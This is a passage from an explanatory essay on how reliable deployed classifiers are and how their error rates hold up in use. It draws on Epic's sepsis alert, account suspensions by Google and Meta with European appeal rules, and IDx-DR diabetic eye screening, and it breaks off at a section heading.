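The Michigan researchers measured how well the scores ranked patients using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At the threshold they examined, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospital stays, or 18%, and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis. About 12% of the alerts were correct.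 The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated with antibiotics in time.

Most of the gap seems to come from how each side defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model developed this way learns to predict sepsis that clinicians have already recognised. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health authorities and ignored scores from after a clinician had intervened. Singh says that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis". However, its figure measured something of little use to a hospital hoping to catch sepsis earlier.

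The same model performed very differently at other hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites outside evaluations of the model's first version with AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than a coin toss) to 0.83.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four American health systems on 227,091 patient visits. The new version did better than the first at every site, and its AUC matched or exceeded most of the values Epic had reported (0.83 to 0.86). To compare the sites, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis.

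| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases (scale of 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of patients without sepsis who set off an alert | 17% | 12% | 6% | 4% |
| Base rate of sepsis in the analysis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The newer model is much better, but its error rate differs between hospitals. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. MetroHealth has the best AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts are correct than in Oregon, because sepsis is less than a third as common at MetroHealth. The researchers suggest that the model is better at spotting infections patients already have when they arrive than those that begin in hospital, which are harder to predict. They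 advise every hospital to run its own test.

Even the 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available. The researchers left them out on Epic's advice, because the model's early scores are unreliable without a blood count. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If those cases count as missed, the model caught about 42% of sepsis cases there.

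The share of correct alerts also depends on what counts as correct. At the same thresholds, only 2% to 4% of individual high scores came within four hours of the onset of sepsis, so a high score would be a poor reason to send a doctor urgently each time. A hospital that instead uses the score to put patients on a watch list for the rest of their stay can expect 13% to 26% of high scores to be right.

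### Rare cases

A random test set contains few examples of anything rare. If a situation arises once in 10,000 cases, a test of 10,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. A classifier that always fails in that situation would lose only 0.01 percentage points of accuracy on average, however serious the consequences. Rare situations can also be common collectively. If there are a thousand kinds, each occurring once in 10,000 cases, one case in ten is unusual in some way.

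Engineers who build systems that can kill people work to much stricter error limits than most machine-learning researchers. The National Academies contrast the 97.0% accuracy that a model published in 2019 achieved on ImageNet with the error rate of one in a billion that these engineers commonly require. By the rule of three, demonstrating a one-in-a-billion error rate through testing alone would take three billion trials without an error.

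The National Academies do not expect better classifiers alone to close this gap and suggest adding safeguards, such as radar that still works when a camera fails. Combining sensors helps most if they fail independently. Two sensors that each fail 3% of the time would then fail together only 0.09% of the time, and six would be needed to bring the chance of all failing together below one in a billion. Real sensors often fail together, for instance in a blizzard, so multiplying their error rates can greatly underestimate how often they all fail.

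### When the classifier changes what it measures

Deploying a classifier can change the cases it receives and the evidence about its errors. Wong, Currey and colleagues identified cases of sepsis partly from orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures. If an alert prompts a doctor to place those orders, the patient is more likely to count as a case of sepsis, and the alert is more likely to look correct. An alert can also look like a false alarm because it led to treatment that prevented sepsis.

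The researchers had some evidence that this did not distort their results much. The recorded rate of sepsis stayed about the same after the new model was introduced, and all four sites had already been using alerts from the old one. Running both versions without showing anyone the scores would have been a cleaner test, but the researchers could not do this because the hospitals relied on the alerts to care for patients.

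The information a classifier receives may change too. *Informative presence and observation in routine health data* (2020) explains that once a prediction model is in use, clinicians are much more likely to record the measurements it needs. If doctors used to order a certain blood test only when they were worried, the order itself was a sign of danger, but it stops being one once they order the test for everyone.

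When a bank blocks a payment and the customer gives up, the bank may never learn whether the payment was legitimate. If it then trains its next classifier only on payments that went through, that classifier will learn little about the kinds of payment the bank blocks most often.

### Adversaries

A classifier's error rate in random trials is a poor estimate of how often it will fail when someone is trying to make it fail. A classifier might fail on one payment pattern in a million, but a fraudster who discovers that pattern can use it ten thousand times. Researchers showed in 2018 that a few stickers on a stop sign could make an image classifier classify it as a speed limit sign. The National Academies describe how others have made a classifier misdiagnose medical scans by altering them in ways that radiologists cannot see.

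The ICRC considers the risk of someone deceiving a classifier already serious on city streets, where most people have no wish to fool a car. The risk would be far worse in war, because the users of a weapon have to assume that the enemy is constantly trying to deceive it. Testers can hire people to attack a system before its release, but a failed attack shows only that those people did not find a weakness in the time they had.

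### Reliability and predictability

The ICRC distinguishes a system's reliability from its predictability. Reliability is how consistently the system functions as intended, without failures. Predictability is how well one can foresee what it will do in a particular circumstance, and with what effects.

An anti-personnel landmine can be extremely reliable, exploding whenever something above a certain weight presses on it. Its mechanism is easy to understand, but the person who lays it does not know who will step on it, or when. In most places where armed forces have used these mines, the effects have been indiscriminate, and in 1997 states agreed on a treaty banning them.

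The mine is a classifier that sorts objects by weight, and a laboratory test would find that it makes almost no mistakes. But weight does not distinguish a soldier from a child, so the test would not measure how often a child sets it off. The testing of Epic's first sepsis model had a milder version of this fault, because the developer checked the model against billing codes, which are an imperfect record of who had sepsis.

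A system can also fail often but predictably. If a car park's camera misreads half of all number plates in heavy rain but almost none in dry weather, the operator can put an attendant at the barrier on wet days. A camera that failed less often but unpredictably might cause more trouble.

A system's predictability depends on its design, its task and its surroundings, so a system that is predictable in one place may not be in another. Testers cannot try every possible input and, according to the ICRC, cannot know what percentage of the possible outcomes they have covered. Machine learning makes this problem worse because the developers do not know exactly what rule the system has learned.

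### Calibration

Some classifiers can indicate when they are likely to be wrong. A classifier is well calibrated if its scores match actual frequencies, so that 80% of payments with a score of 0.8 turn out to be fraudulent. The 1998 spam filter was badly calibrated because its scores for the messages it blocked were too high.

Developers can often correct this with little effort. One method is Platt scaling, in which they pass the raw scores through a curve with two adjustable numbers, fitted to cases with known answers. The National Academies note that this takes very little data. The adjustment can continue during use when the correct answers soon become known. For instance, a self-driving car can detect within seconds whether a pedestrian went where it predicted.

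A well-calibrated classifier can still be useless. At a bank where one payment in a thousand is fraudulent, a program that gave every payment a score of 0.001 would be perfectly calibrated and would catch no fraud. A calibrated classifier's scores match the actual frequencies only on average, and only for cases like those used to calibrate it. As the National Academies stress, developers have to calibrate for the conditions in which the system will be used after its release.

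A more cautious method, conformal prediction, gives a set of possible labels instead of one. Developers use cases with known answers to choose a cut-off for including a label, so that the set contains the correct label, say, 99% of the time. A clear photograph might produce only "fox squirrel", while a blurred one might produce the names of several animals. The system could then act alone when the set has one label and refer all other cases to a person.

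The 99% covers all cases, though, not just those with a single label. If only one case in ten has a single label and all the errors fall among those, 10% of the decisions the system makes alone will be wrong. Developers can measure the error rate for single-label cases separately, but it too will hold only while new cases resemble the old ones.

### Detecting unfamiliar cases

Other programs try to recognise inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as an X-ray that shows a new disease, so that the system can stop and request help. These detectors are also classifiers, and they can flag familiar inputs or miss new ones. They work only if the training data vary in all the important ways future cases might be new, and the National Academies say that nobody can check this before release.

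A detector of unusual inputs is also better suited to catching strange cases than slightly harder ones. The pictures in the rebuilt ImageNet test came from the same website as the originals and showed the same kinds of things, so a detector would probably have flagged few of them, yet the error rate rose by more than ten percentage points.

A classifier can also do well on one measure of reliability and poorly on another. A summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes research that compared accuracy on familiar cases, robustness to distribution shift, resistance to adversaries, calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs. These were largely independent, though some techniques improved all five.

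Stopping must also be safe. An unsure spam filter can deliver the message, but the ICRC notes that a car that stops suddenly on a busy motorway may cause a crash.

Mathematical proof would offer a firmer guarantee than testing. Researchers can prove that some small neural networks will give the same answer when an image is altered in any way within narrow limits. At the end of 2024, according to the National Academies, the networks these methods could handle were orders of magnitude smaller than the best image classifiers. A proof also covers only the changes that researchers have managed to define, and a change in the weather is hard to express as a simple alteration of an image.

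### Monitoring in use

Tests before release cannot settle whether an error rate will hold in use, but operators can keep measuring errors afterwards. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* (2021) argues that medical models need constant monitoring because their predictions get worse as patients and treatments change. Such monitoring is uncommon. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (2026) says that nobody systematically re-evaluates most of the clinical AI tools in use. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025) cites a finding that only about 9% of the healthcare AI models approved by the American regulator had plans for monitoring after release.

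Monitoring a classifier's error rate takes time and requires someone to determine the right answers. Suppose the error rate doubles from one in a thousand to two in a thousand. In 10,000 decisions, the expected number of errors rises from 10 to 20. An operator who checks all 10,000 and investigates if there are 16 or more errors will detect the doubling about 84% of the time, and will have a false alarm about 5% of the time when the rate has not changed. By the time the operator detects the doubling, the classifier has probably made about ten extra errors. This is acceptable if the operator can reverse them, but if each error is fatal, monitoring can only limit the number of further deaths.

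### Narrower conditions of use

Operators can also restrict where, when and for what task a system may act. The ICRC recommends such limits because they reduce the variety of situations a system can meet. It cites aircraft autopilots, which are much easier to make predictable than self-driving cars because the sky is a simpler environment than a road. *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems* gives the example of a cleaning robot, which has to cope with weather, seasons and uneven ground in a park but not in a flat.

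Restricting the conditions in which a system may run reduces the testing it needs. If the camera system with 60 combinations of weather, sensor and population may run only in dry weather with one model of sensor, five combinations remain, and testing each to an error rate of one in a thousand takes 15,000 trials without an error instead of 180,000. To enforce the restriction, something must reliably detect rain and switch the system off. The restriction also makes the system less useful, because people have to do the work on wet days, and it doesn't prevent unexpected events in dry weather.

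### How wrong the error rate can be

Because a tested error rate is uncertain, it helps to work out how much higher the true rate could be before the decision changes. The bank's classifier in the first section wrongly blocked 1% of honest payments when tested. When customers could lift a block by text message at a cost of £2, letting the classifier act alone would remain cheaper than not blocking at all until it blocked about 9.5% of honest payments, more than nine times the tested rate. This assumes it still caught 95% of fraud.

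When a block took days to lift and cost £30, the classifier was worth having only if it blocked fewer than about 0.63% of honest payments, and its tested rate was already too high. If each wrongful block instead did £10,000 of lasting harm, the classifier could block only 19 of 999,000 honest payments, or about one in 53,000, and still be worth having. To show that it met this limit, by the rule of three, the bank would need to test it on nearly 160,000 honest payments without a single wrongful block. The customers in that test would also have to resemble those the bank serves afterwards.

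## Account suspensions: when an appeal fails to undo the harm

Online services sort photographs and posts with classifiers that work much like a spam filter. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* explains that these classifiers determine what stays up, what comes down and what goes to a person for review. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up the Oversight Board to review its moderation decisions.

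When a spam filter makes a mistake, it usually quarantines one message. A moderation system may mistakenly close an entire account, including everything its owner has stored there, and some mistakes also lead to a police report. The usual safeguard is an appeal, which can undo the harm only if it succeeds in time.

### A father's photographs for the doctor

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals to track the problem. His wife then called a nurse, who asked them to send pictures before a video consultation. The doctor prescribed antibiotics, which cleared up the infection. The father's phone had automatically copied the pictures to Google's servers, and two days later Google disabled his account. The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) identifies him only as Mark.

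Companies look for child sexual abuse material in two ways. One compares pictures with digital fingerprints of known images, which would not have matched new photographs like Mark's. The other uses a learned classifier to find images that nobody has reported before. Google developed one in 2018, and it flagged Mark's photographs.

Under the procedure the New York Times describes, a Google employee confirms that a flagged picture meets the legal definition of abuse material before Google locks the account and searches it for more. Google then reports the user to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, as American law requires. Google's head of child safety operations later said that the reviewers had seen no rash or redness in Mark's pictures. They had also found an older video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark thought it probably showed a morning with his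 wife and son.

Mark appealed and explained the infection, but Google rejected his appeal within days and gave no reason. The police had searched his Google data under a warrant within a week of his taking the photographs. The investigator concluded that "no crime occurred" but could not reach Mark, whose phone number and email address no longer worked. Mark learned of the investigation from a letter in December 2021. He appealed again with the police report, and Google refused. In 2022 it told him it was permanently deleting the account.

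He had lost more than a decade of emails, contacts and photographs, as well as his phone service, which Google provided. He could not sign in to other accounts that sent security codes to his old phone number or email address. A father in Houston had the same experience that week while buying a house. The police cleared him too, but Google kept his account closed.

Some coverage left out Google's human reviewers. SiliconANGLE (2022) blamed "robot tech workers" and wrote that Google could not find an employee to consider the context on appeal. EFF, a digital rights group, wrote more accurately that both the software and the employees had failed. A person approved the original decision, so the classifier did not act without supervision. It is less clear whether a person rejected Mark's appeals.

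The police had access to everything Google held on Mark and reached the opposite conclusion. They were deciding whether he had committed a crime, while Google was deciding whether to keep him as a customer. Carissa Byrne Hessick, a law professor quoted by the New York Times, suspects that companies find it easier to refuse service than to work out which photographs of children are appropriate. A company risks much more by restoring an abuser's account than by losing one user it wrongly suspended.

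Google later changed its appeals process. Hill (2022) reported in *Google changes its appeals process for accounts flagged as containing CSAM* that users could give more context when appealing, although Google would still remove and report the material. Google now says that people review all newly identified abuse material before the company acts, that users can appeal up to twice, and that penalties range from a warning to closing the account.

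An account can also contain illegal material without its owner knowing. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* describes an app developer who uploaded a widely used research dataset to Google Drive, unaware that it contained abuse images. Google suspended his accounts and locked him out of them for months. A classifier that judged every image correctly would not have prevented this, because the mistake was about whether he knew the images were there.

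### The Meta bans of 2025 and after

In 2025 tens of thousands of people complained that Meta had wrongly closed their Facebook or Instagram accounts, according to BBC News' *Angry, confused and worried about police*. Meta had accused many of them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation. *Instagram wrongly says some users breached child sex abuse rules* (Muffett, 2025) reproduces the BBC's account of a man in Aberdeen whom Instagram suspended on 4 June. He appealed the same day, and Meta then permanently disabled his Instagram, Facebook and Messenger accounts.

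Many users believed that software had both banned them and rejected their appeals. Meta did not comment on this, so it is not publicly known whether software or people made most of the decisions. In one case, Instagram banned a former teacher, whom the BBC calls Ryan, in May. The BBC understands that a human moderator reviewed the case in June and confirmed the ban. Instagram restored the account at the end of July and apologised, then banned him again hours after the BBC asked about his case.

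Several other users got their accounts back only after the BBC contacted Meta's press office. One student got hers back about seven hours after the BBC raised her case. Even quick reinstatement did not undo all the harm. A man with advanced lung cancer lost access to his online support groups for 12 days, and a dress shop owner lost clients.

Meta admitted to wrongly banning some Facebook groups but denied a wider problem. It said incorrect suspensions had not increased, according to a statement quoted by Slashdot. The complaints do not prove that they had, since a platform with billions of users can have thousands of angry users even if its error rate stays constant.

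In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would use more advanced AI for moderation and rely less on outside contractors, but that people would "continue to play a key role" in appeals against account closures. Later reports changed the meaning of that promise in opposite directions. Notebookcheck's *Instagram* describes people keeping "the lead role", while *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) says that Meta would let AI handle the appeals. Meta's wording could mean that a person decides every appeal or that staff only supervise software that decides them.

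Constantin summarises a New York Times investigation into more recent bans. Camille Hanson, who teaches English online with her husband, had nearly a million followers when Meta flagged her accounts for deletion over alleged fraud. A week later Meta rejected her appeal, which Constantin calls automated, and allowed no further review. Hackers took over the accounts of another user, Athenia Rodney, who then lost them over alleged child abuse material. She recovered them only when the newspaper intervened.

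Meta replied that its older tools had made all five of the bans the newspaper raised, and that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. If the 13% figure is a rate per decision, the new tools could still wrong more people than staff would, by making more decisions. For example, if they made 20% more decisions, they would make about 4% more mistakes.

*Artist starts legal case against Meta for deleting her Instagram account* (Dawson, 2026) reports that Emma Shapiro is suing Meta over the loss of her archive and audience. *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that Instagram's suspension of the American protest movement No Kings made headlines in October.

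### One error in 10,000

Suppose a platform's classifiers make 100 million decisions a year, each about a different person, and wrongly suspend someone in one decision out of 10,000:

100,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 10,000 people wrongly suspended

The system wrongly suspends only 0.01% of the accounts it checks, but that is still as many people as live in a small town. In a test on 10,000 cases, the developers would expect to see one wrongful suspension.

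A classifier's benefits grow with volume along with its errors, so volume alone does not make it worse than the alternatives. But volume does affect whether people can correct the errors. If the platform suspends 90,000 accounts rightly and 10,000 wrongly, reviewing all 100,000 suspensions for 15 minutes each before they take effect would take about 14 full-time workers, compared with about 950 to spend one minute on each of the 100 million decisions.

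The realistic alternative to automatic suspension is therefore to have people confirm only the suspensions, not review all other content. At Meta's scale this is expensive but not absurd. The Wire (2026) reports that, by Meta's own figures, the company removed 36 million pieces of child-exploitation content and 4 million accounts in a year. Spending fifteen minutes on each account would require about 570 full-time reviewers. They would also make mistakes, as in the cases of Mark and Ryan, and many would have to look at disturbing material all day, which is one of Meta's reasons for automating the work.

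### Reasons and complaints under European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act allows a platform to suspend an account automatically, but Article 17 requires the platform to give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The statement must give the facts behind the decision and the law or rule the user allegedly broke, disclose any use of automation, and explain how to challenge the decision. A user suspended over a photograph taken for a doctor can explain this in an appeal only if they know which photograph caused the suspension.

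Article 20, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. If the complaint shows that the suspension was unwarranted, the platform must reverse it without undue delay. Platforms may not decide complaints "solely on the basis of automated means", and qualified staff must supervise the decisions. The article is less clear about how much work a person must do on each case, and an employee who approves a program's recommendations all day may add little.

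Article 20 applies to online platforms, which distribute users' material to the public, so it may not cover a private photo backup like Mark's. Article 17 also covers services that only store material.

Compliance is uneven. Notebookcheck reports that Germany's regulator received more than 2,000 complaints in 2025, most often about restrictions that platforms had not properly explained. American users have less protection. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs Meta In Publisher's Appeal Over Account Ban* describes a ruling that federal law shields Meta from a claim by a Canadian news site over its cancelled account.

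### Why reversal rates are not error rates

Platforms have reversed almost 50 million, or 30%, of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed under the EU's Digital Services Act, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). These figures include decisions about single posts and whole accounts, made by both automated systems and people. The share of all moderation decisions that were wrong may differ from 30%, because appealed decisions are not a random sample.

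In the example above, 10% of the suspensions are wrong. Suppose half of the wrongly suspended users and a tenth of the rightly suspended users appeal, and the reviewers judge every appeal correctly.

| | Wrongly suspended | Rightly suspended | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspensions | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Appeals | 5,000 | 9,000 | 14,000 |
| Accounts restored | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Accounts still suspended | 5,000 | 90,000 | 95,000 |

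The platform reverses 36% of appealed decisions, more than three times the share of suspensions that were wrong. Half of the wrongly suspended users never get their accounts back.

A worse appeals process can make the reversal rate look better. If reviewers wrongly reject one in five valid appeals, the rate falls to 29%, and 6,000 innocent people stay suspended. If the platform hides the appeal form so that only a tenth of wrongly suspended users find it, while rightly suspended users appeal as before, the rate falls to 10%.

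Independent reviews have similar problems. The Digital Services Act lets users take disputes to certified outside bodies, whose decisions do not bind the platforms. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, had received more than 14,000 requests about suspended accounts by March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). More than 5,000 were within its remit, but platforms supplied the relevant content so rarely that it could judge fewer than 150 on their merits. It overturned the platform's decision in 35% of those cases.

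Across all types of dispute, Appeals Centre Europe overturned 59% of the decisions it could examine. The figure rises to 88% if default decisions in the user's favor are included, but most of those were made because the platform failed to send the content. The Centre does not accept disputes about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material, so neither Rodney nor the man from Aberdeen could have used it.

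A better way to estimate the error rate is to check a random sample of suspensions, including those nobody appealed. A second sample, of accounts left open, would show how many violations the system misses. LinkedIn came closer to this when it manually reviewed 75 accounts it had reported to European authorities in late 2021. According to EFF, only 31 involved confirmed abuse material. LinkedIn's reports came from matching fingerprints of known images, so the result doesn't show how often learned classifiers are wrong, and 75 cases are too few to infer much about other companies.

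### The case for acting at once

Platforms act before hearing from the user because leaving harmful material online can also do irreversible damage. A picture of abuse that nobody has reported before may show a child who is still in danger. In 2021 the American child protection centre alerted authorities to more than 4,260 potential new victims, though Mark's son and the boy in Houston were among them. When criminals take over an account, locking it immediately protects both the owner and anyone the criminals might try to cheat.

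The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) examines a case in which Meta acted too slowly. An Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers posted two pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta did not review either threat promptly. The journalist had to complain to Meta employees she knew, and staff found the threats and closed the account only on the second internal review. The Board agreed with the permanent ban but criticised the delay. It cited a survey in which more than 40% of women journalists reported offline harm linked to online attacks.

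People made that decision, and they had good reason to act before hearing from the account's owner. But urgency more easily justifies hiding a threat or freezing an account than deleting years of photographs. The Oversight Board noted that Instagram had no penalty between blocking live broadcasts and permanently closing an account, and suggested a read-only mode or a fixed-term suspension. A platform could freeze an account within seconds and keep its contents until someone had properly considered an appeal.

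That would have saved Mark's emails and photographs, but it would not have spared him the police investigation. A company can restore an account after a mistaken report, but it cannot undo a police search. Careful review therefore has to happen before a report goes to the police, and it also has to be quick where a child may be in danger.

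## Eye screening for diabetes: a diagnosis without a doctor

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, often causes no symptoms until it is advanced, and more than 24,000 Americans lose vision to it every year. Treatment works best early, so doctors recommend regular eye examinations. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that detects the disease in photographs of the retina without a clinician reading them. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes IDx-DR as the first autonomous diagnostic AI system the agency had authorised in any field of medicine.

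### From photograph to referral

A staff member at an ordinary doctor's surgery takes two photographs of each eye, one centred on the optic nerve and one on the fovea, the spot of sharpest vision. An algorithm checks within seconds whether the four pictures show the right area and are sharp and well lit. If they are not, the staff member tries again. After three failed attempts, the staff member widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and can try up to three more times.

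Once the pictures pass, separate detectors search them for signs of retinopathy, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. A learned classifier combines the detectors' outputs to determine whether the patient has "more than mild" disease, which includes any significant swelling at the centre of the retina.

The program reports its result within a minute, according to *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024). The clinic refers patients to an eye specialist if the program detects the disease or if their photographs are still unusable. The other patients should come back for another test in 12 months.

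A specialist examines everyone the classifier refers before any treatment begins. Nobody reviews an all-clear, so the classifier makes only that decision without human supervision.

### The trial behind the authorisation

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten American primary care practices in 2017. None had a previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The staff who operated the system had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same patients and scans showing the thickness of the retina. Experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these images without seeing the system's results. This was a much stricter test than Epic's own check of its sepsis alarm, which relied on billing codes.

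The program detected the disease in 173 of the 198 patients who had it and cleared 556 of the 621 who did not. The sensitivity (the share of diseased patients detected), estimated from these counts with a statistical model, was 87.2%, against a preset target of 85%. The specificity (the share of healthy patients cleared), estimated the same way but corrected for extra high-risk patients the researchers recruited midway through the trial, was 90.7%, against a target of 82.5%. The program could use the photographs of 96.1% of the patients whom the experts could grade.

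Those targets were less demanding than they appear, because the statistical test only had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be somewhat below the 85% target. IDx, which makes the program, paid for the trial. Abràmoff is the company's founder and president (University of Iowa Research Park, 2018). To limit the company's influence, an outside firm locked the software before the trial and withheld the results from IDx until the end.

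An almost identical version of the program had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory set of images. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute much of the drop from that figure to the better reference standard. The experts who graded the laboratory images had seen only the same flat pictures as the program, so they could miss the same swelling.

### A thousand patients

Excluding the extra high-risk recruits, about 19% of the trial's patients had the disease. The table applies the trial's sensitivity and specificity to 1,000 patients with usable photographs, at a disease rate of 20% and then 5%.

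| | 20% have the disease | 5% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly referred | 174 | 44 |
| Missed | 26 | 6 |
| Needlessly referred | 74 | 88 |
| Correctly told to return in a year | 726 | 862 |
| Share of referrals that are correct | 70% | 33% |

If a patient is referred needlessly, a later examination almost completely corrects the mistake. The specialist finds no serious disease and sends the patient home, after an unnecessary trip and perhaps a lost day's pay and some worry.

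A missed case is harder to correct. The 26 patients go home believing that their eyes are fine, and their next test is a year later. That test would catch all but about three of them if it were independent of the first, but whatever hid the disease the first time may hide it again. Worsening disease is easier to detect, though. In the trial, the program missed one of the 38 patients whose photographs showed a threat to their sight, and 4 of 51 when the researchers also counted swelling visible only on the retinal scans. Most missed patients therefore probably have time for a second test, but a few do not, and they may permanently lose sight before it.

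An all-clear also covers only one disease. Six patients in the trial had an enlarged hollow in the optic nerve, a possible sign of glaucoma. The program was not designed to detect glaucoma and did not refer them. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the six had the disease. A patient told that the eye test was normal may skip the examination that would find it.

### Patients who would otherwise have no examination

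Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have eye examinations as often as they should, according to Abràmoff and colleagues. They also cite studies in which ophthalmologists, examining the eye directly, detected only 33%, 34% or 73% of the cases that the reading centre's grading standard would identify.

Suppose half of the 200 diseased patients in the first column see an ophthalmologist, who detects 73% of cases. The ophthalmologist would find 73 people, and even a perfect doctor would find only 100, because the other 100 never have an exam. Photographing everyone during a routine appointment would flag 174 of the 200.

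The test helps those 174 only if they then see a specialist, and the program exceeds the ophthalmologist's 73 only if at least 42% of them go. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025) lists an American study in which IDx-DR assisted human graders and 35.5% of patients attended follow-up within three months, three times the rate in the comparison group. At that rate, only 62 of the 174 would reach a specialist.

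Wolf and colleagues measured attendance directly in a randomised trial of 164 people aged 8 to 21 at a diabetes centre in Baltimore. Half had the IDx-DR test on the spot. The others received a referral to an eye care provider, a leaflet and a scripted explanation of why the examination mattered. All 81 patients in the first group completed an examination, while 18 of 82 (22%) in the second did so within six months.

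The program flagged 25 of the 81 patients, and 16 of those (64%) saw an eye care provider within six months. A retina specialist also read every image, because the FDA has not authorised the program for people under 22. Measured against the specialist's readings, the program had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 78.9%. These rates imply that about 10 of the 25 flagged patients had the disease.

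The difference in completed examinations is very large, but the trial's design nearly guaranteed a difference because the first group did not have to make another appointment. That convenience is the program's main advantage, but a clinic can offer it without a classifier by taking the photographs on site and having a specialist read them remotely. Wolf and colleagues chose referral as the comparison because it is the standard of care, and they recommend that future studies test the program against remote reading. Their trial did not measure whether patients kept more of their sight.

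### Restrictions, repeat tests and liability

The FDA limited IDx-DR to adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The trial had also excluded anyone with blurred vision, persistent vision loss or floaters, since these people need a doctor whatever the screening result. Such limits keep the patients similar to those in the trial, and age seems to matter. Specificity was 78.9% in Baltimore, well below the 90.7% in adults. Abràmoff and colleagues had already found more false alarms in patients under 65, probably because younger retinas are shinier and the program can mistake reflections for fatty deposits.

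The image-quality check prevents the program from clearing someone because of a blurred picture. In the trial, 10 of the 33 patients with unusable photographs had the disease, so clearing them would have been dangerous. Repeating the test every year can catch cases the program missed, provided that patients come back.

Liability can also act as a control measure. The maker of IDx-DR accepts contractual liability in place of the clinicians who use it, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls an "innovative but exceptional arrangement". A family doctor who cannot interpret a retinal image cannot catch the program's mistakes, so holding that doctor liable would do little to prevent them. The maker can improve the detectors or lower the threshold, and has a financial reason to do so if it must pay for the harm. However, compensation cannot restore a patient's sight, and the incentive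 is weak if nobody traces the blindness back to an all-clear given years before.

Doctors want similar protection with newer software. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Groups representing healthcare providers replied that developers should be responsible for the safety of these devices because developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*).

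### The reject option

A classifier does not have to decide every case. In *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow worked out when a program that recognises patterns should decline to answer and pass the case on, which engineers call the reject option. If p is the probability that the program's best guess is right, it should refer the case to a person when:

(1 − p) × cost of an error > cost of referral

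If an error costs £100 and having a person review a case costs £5, the program should refer every case in which its confidence is below 95%. A higher cut-off produces fewer errors but more work for people.

In eye screening the two errors have different costs, so their cut-offs differ. Suppose that missing the disease costs £2,000, a needless trip to a specialist costs £100, and paying an expert to read the photographs remotely costs £10. For a patient with probability p of disease, an all-clear has an expected cost of £2,000 × p, and sending the patient to a specialist has an expected cost of £100 × (1 − p). The remote reader is the cheapest choice when both exceed £10, which is when p is between 0.5% and 90%. Below 0.5% the program should give the all-clear by itself, and above 90% it should send the patient straight to the specialist.

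The range narrows as human review becomes more expensive, and disappears at about £95 per review. The program should then decide every case itself, giving the all-clear when the probability of disease is below about 4.8% and referring the patient to a specialist when it is above. The threshold formula for spam filters gives the same figure. The calculation assumes that the expert is always right. If not, the expected harm of the expert's errors must be added to the £10 cost of a review. The program's probabilities must also be well calibrated, or it will refer the wrong cases.

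IDx-DR uses only part of this idea. It rejects poor photographs, but it sorts every usable one into "disease" or "no disease", even when the signs are borderline.

### Rejected photographs in Thailand

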